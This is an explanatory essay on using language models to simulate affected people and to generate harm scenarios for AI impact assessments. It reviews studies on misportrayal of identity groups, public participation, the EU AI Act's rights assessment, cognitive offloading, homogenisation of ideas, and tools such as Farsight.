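In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared simulated participants with 3,200 real ones. They asked four models to answer questions as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. They also collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them. One question asked what it was like to belong to the group in American society.

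In a study by Wang and colleagues, models answering as a person with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons, which covered four models and six measures of similarity. The same pattern appeared in 16 of the 24 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 for white people. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because writers seldom state their own identity, so text that names a group often comes from outsiders. The problem did not affect every group, and it largely disappeared when the task was to label messages as offensive.

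The simulated members of a group also disagreed with one another much less than real members did. When Wang and colleagues sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically fell into only three. They raised the model's "temperature", which makes its choice of words more random, but the text became nonsense before the answers were as varied in meaning as people's. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often made the answers more like those of real group members, but differences remained.

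A clinic that consulted 100 simulated patients might therefore hear one opinion many times and mistake it for agreement. But the models date from 2023, and Wang and colleagues do not extend their claims to models trained on text that records who wrote it. The findings are a reason to distrust particular simulations, but the argument from standing would apply even to a perfect one. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) also concludes that models can complement human participants but cannot replace them.

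A team that only wants a longer list of harms may not need to simulate social groups. Wang and colleagues tested ways of getting more varied answers from models. One of their questions was about the harms of an app for renting other people's personalities. Prompts with random personal details, such as owning a cat called George, generally produced at least as much variety as prompts with race, gender or age. Star signs also worked well for one model. Prompts like these can widen a search for harms without anyone claiming that the output represents Black women or blind people.

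### What members of the public noticed

Involving real people can also bring out harms that experts overlook. For *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited to include a range of ages and ethnic groups. Each person chose a use of AI and described its benefits, the harms it could cause through misuse or failure, and what would happen if nobody developed it. They then said whether it should go ahead.

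The participants raised some harms that an expert list had missed or treated in less detail, including distrust of AI, distrust of institutions, and stalled progress. One participant expected people to lose trust in medical professionals. This suggests that a patient whom the therapy software has misjudged may avoid all therapists afterwards. Experts discussed environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data, which participants seldom mentioned.

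Mun and colleagues also found that the perceived harm of *not* developing a use predicted people's verdicts better than the perceived harms of developing it. An assessment that lists only the harms of development would leave out the consideration most closely linked to these people's decisions. Participants also saw advantages in going without AI. About a quarter mentioned less dependence on technology, and 13% mentioned more contact between people. A patient might similarly tell the clinic that being asked how they feel is part of the treatment.

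The comparison with experts is loose because the expert list was written for different uses. The participants were English speakers on an online survey platform. The researchers analysed about a quarter of the answers by hand, then used GPT-4 to categorise the rest. A capable model might also list distrust in institutions if asked for enough harms. The study is therefore good evidence that the public can add to expert lists, but weaker evidence that only the public could make these additions. The survey also did not satisfy anyone's claim to be heard, since the participants had no influence over a product.

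### Consultation for show, and the cost of doing it properly

Consultation often changes nothing, as its critics can point out. A company may invite patients to a workshop after signing the contract, then advertise their involvement. Agnew and colleagues agree that shallow participation can create a false appearance of inclusion. But people who attended a sham workshop can publicly call it a sham, which simulated patients cannot do. A clinic could make such criticism easier by publishing what patients asked for, what it changed, and why it refused the rest.

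Cost is a more serious difficulty, and was part of the reason why Zhang and colleagues built AFRIA. For a small clinic, the alternative to generated scenarios may be no assessment at all, and a patient harmed by a foreseeable fault gains nothing from the clinic's high standards for consultation. This is a good argument for using a model to prepare an assessment. It does not follow that the clinic can skip the patients, because asking people can be fairly cheap. Mun and colleagues' survey took a median of 25.2 minutes, and they paid $9.67 an hour:

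295 × (25.2 ÷ 60) × $9.67 ≈ $1,200

Platform fees and the researchers' time would add to this, but a clinic could learn a lot from ten patients. The greater danger is that managers who can get simulated opinions for a few dollars will see real consultation as a luxury.

Consultation can also hurt people. Asking someone who has recently been suicidal to imagine the software missing their crisis could cause distress, and Agnew and colleagues concede that their practical objections to simulation do not remove this reason for using it. They recommend asking the affected communities whether they want to give up their role. The clinic could ask a patients' organisation that question, or invite former patients to take part instead. If it still used a simulation, it would at least have let others make that choice.

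### Shared blind spots and interests

A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, however fair the judge is. Independence matters separately from skill, partly because outsiders cannot easily check whether an interest has influenced a decision. A few companies build the leading language models, and many products that need assessment are built on those models. If the therapy software ran on one company's model and the clinic used the same company's model to assess it, the company would in effect be assessing its own work.

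A developer can introduce favouritism without intending to. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) point out in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* that whoever runs an assessment influences which effects it covers and which values come first. They cite a warning that companies may concentrate on the risks least disruptive to their business. Developers make similar choices when they decide what counts as a good answer during training, and those choices affect every assessment that uses the model.

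The evidence for such a bias is thin. None of the ten model reviews of the "Sephora kids" proposal mentioned the environmental impact of the AI tools, which the industry has reason to play down. But only one of the two human ethicists raised it, and few of the people in Mun and colleagues' survey mentioned environmental harm. An ordinary oversight would explain the omission at least as well as the industry's interests do.

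Shared blind spots would be a problem even without any conflict of interest. Imagine 100 clinics that each assess the same software. If the staff at each clinic have a 30% chance of missing a certain harm, and their mistakes are independent, about 70 clinics will notice it and can warn the others. Now suppose all 100 use one model that misses 10% of such harms. The model is better on average, but when it misses a harm, probably no clinic will notice it.

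A defender of automation could reply that people are not independent either. Developers often have similar backgrounds, and employees have a direct interest in their employer's success, as did the junior researcher who had doubts about the face-swapping program. A model is also easier than a person to test for some kinds of favouritism. An assessor could describe the same product to it twice, once as the work of the model's own developer and once as a competitor's, and compare the verdicts.

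Such a test would reveal a bias towards one company but not a blind spot common to the whole industry, because the model would be equally lenient both times. Using models from several developers would help only if their blind spots differed. People with no stake in the industry, such as patients, trade unionists or regulators, could provide a better check. Kieslich and colleagues propose asking members of the public, as well as developers and professional users, to write their own stories about how a technology might affect them. The conflict of interest would be smaller if a public body trained a model for assessment, although all the clinics using that model could still make the same mistake.

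### What the law asks

The rights assessment that AFRIA partly automates is a duty under the EU's AI Act. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, applies to certain "deployers", the organisations that use a system rather than build it. They include public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, the deployer must describe:

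- how it will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market, and updates the assessment if circumstances change. The Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk. If the mood-reading software counts as emotion recognition, a public clinic would probably have to carry out the assessment, though a purely private practice might not.

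The article supports the argument from accountability more than the argument from standing. It requires the deployer to give an account to an authority, but not to state why the risks are acceptable or to wait for the authority's approval. The deployer must list the groups affected but need not speak to them. The Act's preamble suggests involving their representatives where appropriate, but does not require it.

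Article 27 also requires the European Commission's AI Office to develop a template for a questionnaire, "including through an automated tool", to make compliance simpler for deployers. The article does not specify whether the tool may draft answers or only guide people through the questions. In either case, the legal duty stays with the deployer. A document from the Council of the EU lists guidelines with such a template as in preparation.

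The duty does not apply yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved its start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the implementation difficulties partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by digital rights groups, criticises the delay. It notes that systems on the market before the new date may escape the full obligations unless someone substantially modifies them, and that a separate transitional rule gives public authorities until 2 August 2030.

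EDRi welcomes lawmakers' decision to keep the rights assessment, which industry had pressed them to remove or replace, but sees a possible loophole. Deployers are allowed to reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment, and some might claim that it covers everything. A data protection assessment of the therapy software would cover who can see the recordings. It could easily omit the harm done when a therapist listens less carefully after seeing a low score, because that harm does not come from a leak or misuse of data.

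The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, gives affected people a larger part in HUDERIA, its method for assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method, which the Council's committee on AI adopted in November 2024, consists of analysing the system's context, engaging with stakeholders, assessing the risks and their impact, and planning how to reduce them. A clinic following HUDERIA would therefore seek the views of patients and others affected, and use them in judging how serious the risks were. But HUDERIA is guidance that governments and organisations may adopt or adapt, so it does not itself oblige any clinic to consult its patients.

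## How generated scenarios may weaken people's own thinking

An assessment can change the people who carry it out. A developer who spends an afternoon imagining how the mood-reading software could fail a patient may design the next version differently, whatever the final document says. The displacement argument holds that generated scenarios put this benefit at risk:

1. Much of an assessment's value lies in what the assessors learn by doing it.
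2. When a model generates the scenarios, the assessors no longer do that work.
3. Generated scenarios therefore remove much of the assessment's value.

*Speculative Model Risk in Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), another paper on the storytelling method, raises this worry about AHA! and similar tools. Zhao and colleagues fear that people who leave reflection to AI will rely on its judgement and find it harder to notice ethical problems themselves. They cite an experiment on essay writing to support the claim that automation reduces reflection.

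The argument applies even when the scenarios are good. An excellent list could displace more thinking than a poor one, because people would have less reason to question it. But the argument concerns only part of an assessment's value. If a generated scenario leads a company to fix a fault, patients benefit even if nobody at the company learned anything.

### What people learn from doing an assessment

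A small classroom study gives some support to the claim that assessors learn by doing. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 students on an AI ethics course assess an imaginary product, a lifelike video chatbot. Half of the teams assessed a version for general use, and half assessed a version that would interview job applicants. Within each team, students played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. They filled in one of three real assessment forms, from the Canadian government, a US government council or Microsoft. The activity took one 80-minute class, and the students answered the same questions before and after it.

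| Average rating out of 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about uses of generative AI | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Excitement about uses of generative AI | 4.11 | 3.94 |
| Responsibility of machine-learning experts, compared with others, for addressing the problems | 4.24 | 4.50 |

Nineteen students, half of the group, changed their rating of concern, and 15 of them became more concerned. After the exercise, some students prioritized effects on people who would never use the product, such as workers it might replace. Nobody had listed these effects beforehand. More students also suggested remedies.

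Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. If students were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 4 would occur about 2% of the time. That calculation treats the students as independent, but teammates had just discussed the product together. The study also measured opinions straight after the class, so it can't show whether the students would act differently months later.

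A bigger problem for the displacement argument is that every student filled in a form and none just read a finished assessment, so the study can't separate the effect of doing the work from the effect of seeing the questions. The questions clearly influenced what students worried about. Only five students added stereotyping to their main concerns, and all five had used the Microsoft form. Only the US form asked about children, and several students who had used it became worried about children. If people can pick up a concern from a question on a form, they may also pick one up from a generated scenario.

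### Handing over mental effort

Generated scenarios could weaken people's own thinking in at least four ways. People may leave the thinking to the model, get stuck on the first ideas it gives them, end up with the same ideas as everyone else, or lose moral skill through lack of practice. The main studies concern essays, office work, short stories and product ideas, so they are only indirect evidence about ethical evaluation.

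Cognitive offloading is using a tool for mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite. In it, 54 people wrote short essays on questions from an American college entrance test. Eighteen could use only ChatGPT, 18 could search the web without AI, and 18 had no help. Some questions were moral, such as whether fortunate people have a greater obligation to help others, but nobody had to assess a product.

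After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. Kosmyna and colleagues also used caps to record electrical activity in the participants' brains. They reported that activity at different points on the scalp was least closely linked in the ChatGPT group, which they took as a sign of lower mental engagement.

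In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that the original study needed about 159 participants. They find its description of the brain analysis too unclear to check, and point out that weaker links between brain signals do not necessarily mean less engagement. They also note that participants who searched the web could quote their essays as well as those who had no help, which does not fit the idea that relying more on any tool harms thinking more.

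The simple explanation for the quoting result is that people don't remember sentences they didn't write. The result is not evidence that ChatGPT damaged anyone's memory. It could still matter for an assessment, because a project manager who pastes 20 generated harms into a report and can't recall any of them an hour later is unlikely to design around them or be able to discuss them with a patient's family.

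Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues report better recall among those who had written unaided first. This suggests that teams should think for themselves before using a model, but the groups were very small and everyone was writing on a topic they had already covered.

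Newer evidence from tutoring software points in a similar direction. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with such software over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. Although the analysis does not replicate the essay experiment, it is more relevant to the displacement argument because it concerns what people can do afterwards without help.

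Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, studied ordinary work instead. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks. The workers said that they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of critical thinking by:

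e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.50

For example, someone with a 60% chance of thinking critically would have a 43% chance if their confidence in the AI were one point higher. Each additional point of confidence in one's own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds of thinking critically. An untrained project manager who trusts the model but doubts their own grasp of ethics therefore has the combination of attitudes associated with the least critical thinking.

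These associations come from people's descriptions of their own work, so they do not show that trust in AI causes people to think less. In most examples, workers also reported that AI reduced the effort of thinking. Lee and colleagues point out that these workers may have done the same thinking with better support, left some of it to the AI, or thought less overall. They may also have confused an easier task with easier thinking. The same explanations would be possible if an assessor said that a list of harms "saved a lot of effort".

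The workers' reasons suggest when displacement is likely. One sales representative had a daily quota to meet and no time to think about the output. Others thought that checking was somebody else's job. But 116 of the 319 described thinking critically to avoid a bad outcome, and the researchers, most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, conclude that people check more thoroughly when the stakes are high. This is reassuring only if assessors see the assessment as important. A manager who sees it as a form to complete before the launch may check a list of possible injuries no more carefully than the minutes of a meeting.

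### Fixation on the first ideas

Even someone who works hard on an assessment may never get far from the model's ideas. This is fixation, or getting stuck on the first ideas one has or is shown. If the first five generated scenarios for the therapy software are all about wrong scores, the team might spend an hour discussing patients with unusual expressions, poor lighting and bad cameras, and never ask whether patients want software to analyse their faces at all.

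Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found signs of this in fiction. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest worked alone. On a measure of similarity in meaning, stories by people with access to the ideas were about 5% closer to the AI's idea than stories by people who worked alone. Some resemblance is expected, because the writers had asked for an idea to build on. The experiment can't show what stories they would have thought of without one.

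PAUSE describes more direct evidence from design, a study in which novice designers used the image generator Midjourney. They produced less varied designs than people who used an ordinary image search or no aid, and they often copied elements of the generated images. Because the people using image search also saw examples, the comparison suggests that seeing examples does not fully explain the result.

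People can also become fixated without AI. The students in the classroom study took on concerns from whichever human-written form they had used. A list of generated scenarios that covers many kinds of harm could even be less restrictive than a short official checklist. How fixated a team becomes depends largely on what it sees first and whether it has already written down its own ideas.

### Convergence across users

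Fixation affects one person or team, but if many people use the same model, their ideas may also become more alike. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, 600 other people rated stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Stories by writers who could request five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (suitability for the audience and potential as a published book). Writers who scored lower on a word test of creativity gained most. But the stories written with AI help were more similar to one another.

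The same could happen in a clinic. In an invented example, five employees working alone each think of six harms and together name 20 different ones. After reading the same generated list, each names eight, but together they name only 12, so the clinic learns of fewer harms even though each employee lists more.

In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments by Lee and Chung. Across five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced the variety of ideas in 37 of 45 comparisons. In an extreme case, each participant had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, where Meincke and Terwiesch work, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people without ChatGPT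 were all distinct.

Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran Lee and Chung's analysis on the original data and got the same main results. This rules out some calculation errors, but it does not show that new participants would behave the same way. The original experiments used GPT-3.5, and each person submitted only one idea. People who submit a single idea will often choose the most obvious suggestion, whereas an assessment team would normally collect many harms.

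The broadest evidence comes from *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), which combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety. The conference paper on the same review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, gives the size of the effect as d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from AI-assisted work would be higher than one from unaided work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

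*Doom Researching* (2026), which discusses the review, reports that the effect was stronger in tasks that limited the range of possible ideas than in open-ended ones. Listing the harms of a particular product is probably a limited task. But convergence is not always bad in an assessment. If nine clinics all notice the danger of missed crises, they have all noticed something important. Convergence is a problem when assessments leave out unusual harms, such as one that affects only patients who take their calls in a shared bedroom.

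When many people rely on the same model, they can make the same mistakes, as the 100 clinics did in the earlier example. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites evidence of such correlated errors. Convergence among users makes this worse, because staff who might have noticed a harm the model missed are already focused on the model's list. In a Knowledge at Wharton article, Meincke suggests that teams start with human ideas and try several models.

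### Loss of moral skill

The effects described so far could occur in a single afternoon. In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Shannon Vallor raised a slower danger called moral deskilling, the loss of moral skill through lack of practice. Drawing on Aristotle, Vallor argued that people learn to judge well by repeatedly dealing with real situations, much as they learn a craft. Technology that takes over those situations can deprive them of this practice. Vallor also thought that well-designed technology could improve moral skill.

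Lee and colleagues cite a similar point that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in general in the 1980s. When machines take over routine work and leave the exceptions to people, those people lose the practice that would have prepared them. In the clinic's case, a language model might deal well with dozens of ordinary products and then miss a problem with the next one, when the person reviewing its output has not thought through a case unaided in years.

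*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' use of AI, suggests that students who often hand over their work may become less able to do it, which gives them more reason to hand over the next task. The researchers present this cycle as a possibility raised by their findings. The students did not become more careful users as they advanced in their studies or gained experience with AI. The study concerns learning at university, not moral judgement.

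Direct evidence that AI weakens moral skill would require following assessors for years, with some using generated scenarios and others not. Without such evidence, the argument depends partly on how much practice assessments provide. People make moral judgements every day at work and at home, so their moral sense is unlikely to depend on one assessment a year. But everyday life provides little practice at tracing how a score on a therapist's screen could hurt a patient. Many assessors have never learned to do this, so the risk for them is never acquiring the skill rather than losing it.

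This danger would remain even if models improved, because people correct a more reliable model less often and so get less practice at finding harms themselves. If the model also became better than people at finding harms, society might accept the loss of skill, as it has accepted that few people can navigate by the stars. The loss would be harder to accept where someone is still accountable for the verdict, because that person needs to understand the reasons for it.

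### From thinking of harms to reviewing them

People who carry out impact assessments have already noticed some of these problems. Buçinca and colleagues interviewed nine professionals with experience or expertise in responsible AI, seven from a large technology company and two from universities. Each first thought of harms for one of the five test systems, then looked through the ones AHA! had produced. All nine found sensible harms they thought they would otherwise have missed. One had not considered the stress on content moderators, and another had not considered that being refused a loan could affect an applicant's mental health.

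They disagreed about when to use the tool. Some wanted teams to begin with it, because many teams have no training and no idea where to start. Others preferred to use it during brainstorming, when people run out of ideas. One wanted it only as a later check, so that teams could not just tick boxes and "call it a day". A policy specialist recommended it as a starting point but also wondered whether teams should think for themselves and "learn to flex this muscle". Buçinca and colleagues recommend using it mainly as a later check.

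The interviews can't show whether generated scenarios weaken people's own thinking, because all the participants thought of harms before seeing the tool's, and they were specialists rather than busy developers. They found new harms after seeing the tool's list, which is evidence that such a list can help people who have already done some thinking.

Several of them also worried about how many harms there were to review. AHA! had produced an average of more than 800 for each system, and the policy specialist expected that most of the work would be finding the ones a team could act on.

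The size of the task is easy to estimate for AFRIA, the version without crowd workers, which filled about 438 cells for each system. At one minute per cell, the review would take:

438 × 1 minute ≈ 7.3 hours

One minute per cell is short, since a cell contained two harms on average and the reviewer would have to decide whether each applied to the product. The reviewer would spend about an hour of the total on cells with a meaningless vignette or no meaningful harm. A reviewer with only two hours would have about 16 seconds per cell.

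At that speed, even a careful reviewer would have to skim. The team could use a model to shorten the list, but then its output would also determine which harms got attention. One of the professionals objected to automatic severity scores for this reason, asking whose values they would reflect. Grouping similar harms would involve less judgement and save some time, but a reviewer might then overlook an unusual harm in a familiar group.

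### Whether there was any thinking to displace

The strongest reply to the displacement argument is that many teams would not have reflected otherwise, so a tool would have no thinking to displace. Many model cards have no section on risks, which is one sign of this. One of the professionals who tried AHA! described product teams as "starting from basically zero". *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is about practitioners who doubt that responsible AI (RAI) work is relevant to them. Ten minutes with a generated list would be an improvement for these practitioners.

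The overall effect depends on how many teams of each kind there are. Suppose that 20 out of 100 teams would each have spent four hours thinking about harms, and the other 80 would have spent none. That makes 80 hours. With a scenario generator, the careful teams cut their time to one hour each, and the others spend half an hour each reading the output:

20 × 1 + 80 × 0.5 = 60 hours

The total has fallen, although four-fifths of the teams now think more. If those 80 teams spent a full hour each, the total would rise to 100 hours. Hours are a crude measure, since an hour of reading may involve less thought than an hour of discussion. It also matters which teams were the careful ones. If they were building medical products and the others photo filters, a gain in total hours could hide a serious loss.

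The reply is also weaker over a longer period, because a team that does nothing today might still start to assess harms properly after a complaint, a new regulation or the arrival of a worried colleague. An empty risk section at least shows that the work is missing. Once a model has filled it with plausible harms, a manager or regulator may think the team has done the work. A reviewer could check by asking the team to describe one of the harms without looking at the document, and to explain how it would happen to a patient at their own clinic.

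## Experiments on tools that help people think of harms

Researchers can test whether a tool supports or displaces people's thinking by taking it away and seeing what they can do alone. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) did this in *Farsight* with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. All 42 had written prompts, the instructions that turn a general language model into a product such as an email summariser. The tool, also called Farsight, lets users edit, delete and add to the harms a model suggests.

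### Thinking of harms alone afterwards

Farsight appears inside the program where people write prompts. A symbol shows how many news reports in the AI Incident Database resemble the current prompt. Clicking it opens a sidebar with those reports and some generated uses and harms. From there, the user can open a tree that starts with the product and branches into its uses, the stakeholders in each use, and the harms to each stakeholder. Farsight Lite has the symbol and the sidebar but no tree.

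Each participant worked on three products in the same order:

1. For up to ten minutes, they listed the harms of an email summariser without help.
2. For up to 25 minutes, they listed the harms of a program that detects toxic language, using Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide. The guide combined Microsoft's advice on anticipating harm with a list of harm types.
3. For up to ten minutes, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

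Fourteen people used each tool in the second task. Wang and colleagues then compared the first list with the third.

| Tool used in the second task | Average change in the number of harms listed alone |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

These results count against displacement, at least in the short term. After reading a model's suggestions, people found more harms in a new product by themselves. Practice can't fully explain the gain, because the people with the guide had as much practice and did not improve. But three of them listed fewer harms the second time, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide had tired them, so some of the gap between the groups may come from fatigue rather than from the tool's help. The researchers also tested whether each group had improved, but not whether the groups differed.

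The third task came almost immediately after the second, so the gain may have lasted only minutes. One participant planned to keep using the sequence of uses, stakeholders and harms, but nobody checked whether any participants did so the following week.

The extra harms seemed to be about as likely and as severe as the earlier ones, though the evidence for this is poor. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the study's researchers, rated its 989 harms without knowing which tool each participant had used. Three people rated each harm. Average likelihood and severity did not change significantly for any tool, but the raters barely agreed. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. When one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, the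 three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. Averages of such ratings could easily hide a real change in quality. The disagreement is also a reason not to rank harms on the opinion of one or two experts.

Participants also changed how they looked for harms. At first, most started with technical faults, such as an inaccurate summary. Afterwards, more people in all three groups started by considering who would use the product and how. One participant first thought about how to protect the AI company and later thought about its users. People who had used the full version of Farsight were especially likely to start considering those who never use the product, and harms that lead to further harms. With the mood-reading software, someone who thinks this way would also ask what a relative might do after hearing a wrong score.

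The full version of Farsight did not help people list more harms on their own than Farsight Lite did. Farsight Lite did slightly better, but with 14 people per group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the result does not support the idea that people must edit a model's output, not just read it, to learn from it.

Some participants clearly built on Farsight's suggestions. One suggestion was that online moderators might use the toxicity detector, and another was that hate groups might use it to find recruits. One participant combined the two and added that hate groups could send moderators death threats. Even far-fetched suggestions helped some participants. One example was that fraudsters might use a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims, though other participants found this suggestion useless.

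### Teams with and without AI

Farsight's users worked alone, but companies often assess products in teams. Govers and colleagues held five workshops with 28 people to design their brainstorming tool, then ten more with 54 people to test it. In the test, six teams assessed a companion chatbot and four assessed a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Half of the teams for each product had the AI tool.

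Most teams used one of two structured methods. In a "futures wheel", the team imagines that the product has become common, writes down what would happen next, and then asks what would follow from each result. In an "empathy map", the team chooses a person and imagines what that person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. Two of the chatbot teams worked on a blank canvas instead. All the teams listed benefits, risks and mitigations (ways to reduce the risks), all of which Govers and colleagues call "impacts".

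| | Benefits | Risks | Mitigations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, with AI | 68 | 96 | 78 | 242 |
| Chatbot, without AI | 29 | 80 | 54 | 163 |
| Difference | +134% | +20% | +44% | +48% |
| Kidney system, with AI | 33 | 46 | 59 | 138 |
| Kidney system, without AI | 27 | 42 | 29 | 98 |
| Difference | +22% | +10% | +103% | +41% |

Govers and colleagues report the 48% rise for the chatbot, but for the kidney system they give a rise of 22%. Their own counts show a rise of 41%, and 22% is the figure for benefits alone. On the other hand, the kidney teams with AI had 14 members in total and those without had 11. Per person, the rise was only about 11%:

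(138 ÷ 14) ÷ (98 ÷ 11) ≈ 1.11

The totals also exaggerate how much the tool helped people think of harms. The number of risks rose by 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. Most of the additional impacts were benefits and mitigations, which an assessment also needs. But a team that wants a longer list of harms can expect a much smaller gain than 48%.

Five people rated each impact. For the chatbot, the AI-assisted teams did significantly better on six of eight measures, including how plausible the impacts were and how well the mitigations would work, but no better on the two measures of creativity. Their risks scored about 0.3 points higher for plausibility on a five-point scale. For the kidney system, the AI-assisted teams' risks were more specific to the product and their mitigations more effective, but they improved little on the other measures.

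Govers and colleagues conclude that AI helps most when a team knows enough about the subject to build on its suggestions. This is plausible, since most members of the kidney teams came from computing. But the raters worked in law or AI engineering, so they may not have recognised good points about transplants.

A more basic problem is that only one team used each combination of product, method and AI access, so the study compares three chatbot teams with three others, and two kidney teams with two others. The significance tests used ratings of hundreds of impacts, but impacts from the same team are not independent. One unusually lively team could account for much of a difference. The results are promising, but they need repeating with many more teams.

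The workshop results also suggest that the tool did not displace people's own ideas on a large scale during the sessions, since people with the tool wrote about as many ideas of their own as people without it. Fewer than 25% of the ideas in the AI-assisted teams came directly from the tool. If that share applies to the 380 impacts those teams listed, their 29 members wrote at least 285 themselves, or 9.8 each. The 25 people without AI wrote 261, or 10.4 each. However, some of the ideas counted as people's own may have been variations on generated ones, and the researchers did not test what anyone could do alone afterwards.

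People also identified societal and long-term risks more often, while the tool mostly identified errors the product might make. A team that relied on the tool to assess the mood-reading software might get a good list of scoring errors but little about how therapy changes when patients know that software is analysing their faces.

### When and how a model should help

The first version of the workshop tool added an idea to the team's board every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The second version responded only when someone asked it to.

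Most participants wanted to think for themselves first. One said that nobody in the team wanted to use the tool "until we'd come up with our own ideas first". In the early stages, they preferred a few words hinting at a neglected area to a complete idea. They turned to the tool mainly when they ran out of ideas or time. One participant noticed that when time ran out, the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

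Participants were happier to let the tool do the sorting. Teams regularly had it group similar impacts, and some people also wanted it to take notes. Participants valued real incidents too, such as cases of romance fraud involving chatbots, but Farsight's users rated its incident reports lower than its other features. Some of those reports were hardly relevant, such as general articles about chatbots inventing facts when the product was a maths tutor. Incidents probably help when they closely match the product, and otherwise take up time.

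These are preferences, and people do not always prefer what helps them most. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of order directly by asking 60 people to think of points to support a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness increases the risk of certain illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to write three ideas of their own first.

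| | GPT-4 from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ideas | 3.87 | 5.57 |
| Overlap with GPT-4's ideas (higher means more overlap) | 0.899 | 0.648 |
| Feeling of ownership, out of 7 | 3.97 | 4.99 |
| Confidence in own creativity, out of 7 | 4.63 | 5.30 |

The difference in the number of ideas narrowly missed statistical significance. The other differences were significant, but the lower overlap is partly automatic, since people can't copy suggestions they haven't seen. The variety of each person's ideas, which matters more to an assessor who wants to cover many kinds of harm, did not differ significantly.

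The results on ownership and confidence may be more useful. One person who had used GPT-4 from the start said its speed made their own thinking seem pointless. People who regard the harms on a list as their own may be more willing to defend them to a manager. But the task did not involve ethical assessment, and Qin and colleagues did not test what people could do later without GPT-4. Their experiment supports starting with one's own ideas, but it does not show that this leads to a better assessment.

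### Teams that felt calmer

Govers and colleagues also asked participants to imagine they were responsible for the product and rate how they would feel. The table shows the chatbot teams' scores out of 5 after the workshop.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 1.77 | 2.47 |
| Sense of control | 2.89 | 2.04 |
| Confidence in assessing the risks | 3.80 | 3.03 |
| Comfort with using the chatbot or recommending it to friends and family | 2.74 | 1.97 |
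| Belief that it would need continued oversight | 2.60 | 2.52 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. For the kidney system, none was.

Govers and colleagues treat the change as an improvement, and it may be one. A team that has worked out what could go wrong and what to do about it has reason to feel more in control. Too much anxiety can also stop people from thinking. Some of Farsight's users felt scared or disappointed because the tool showed them many harms and no remedies, and one warned that people have a limited "empathy quota".

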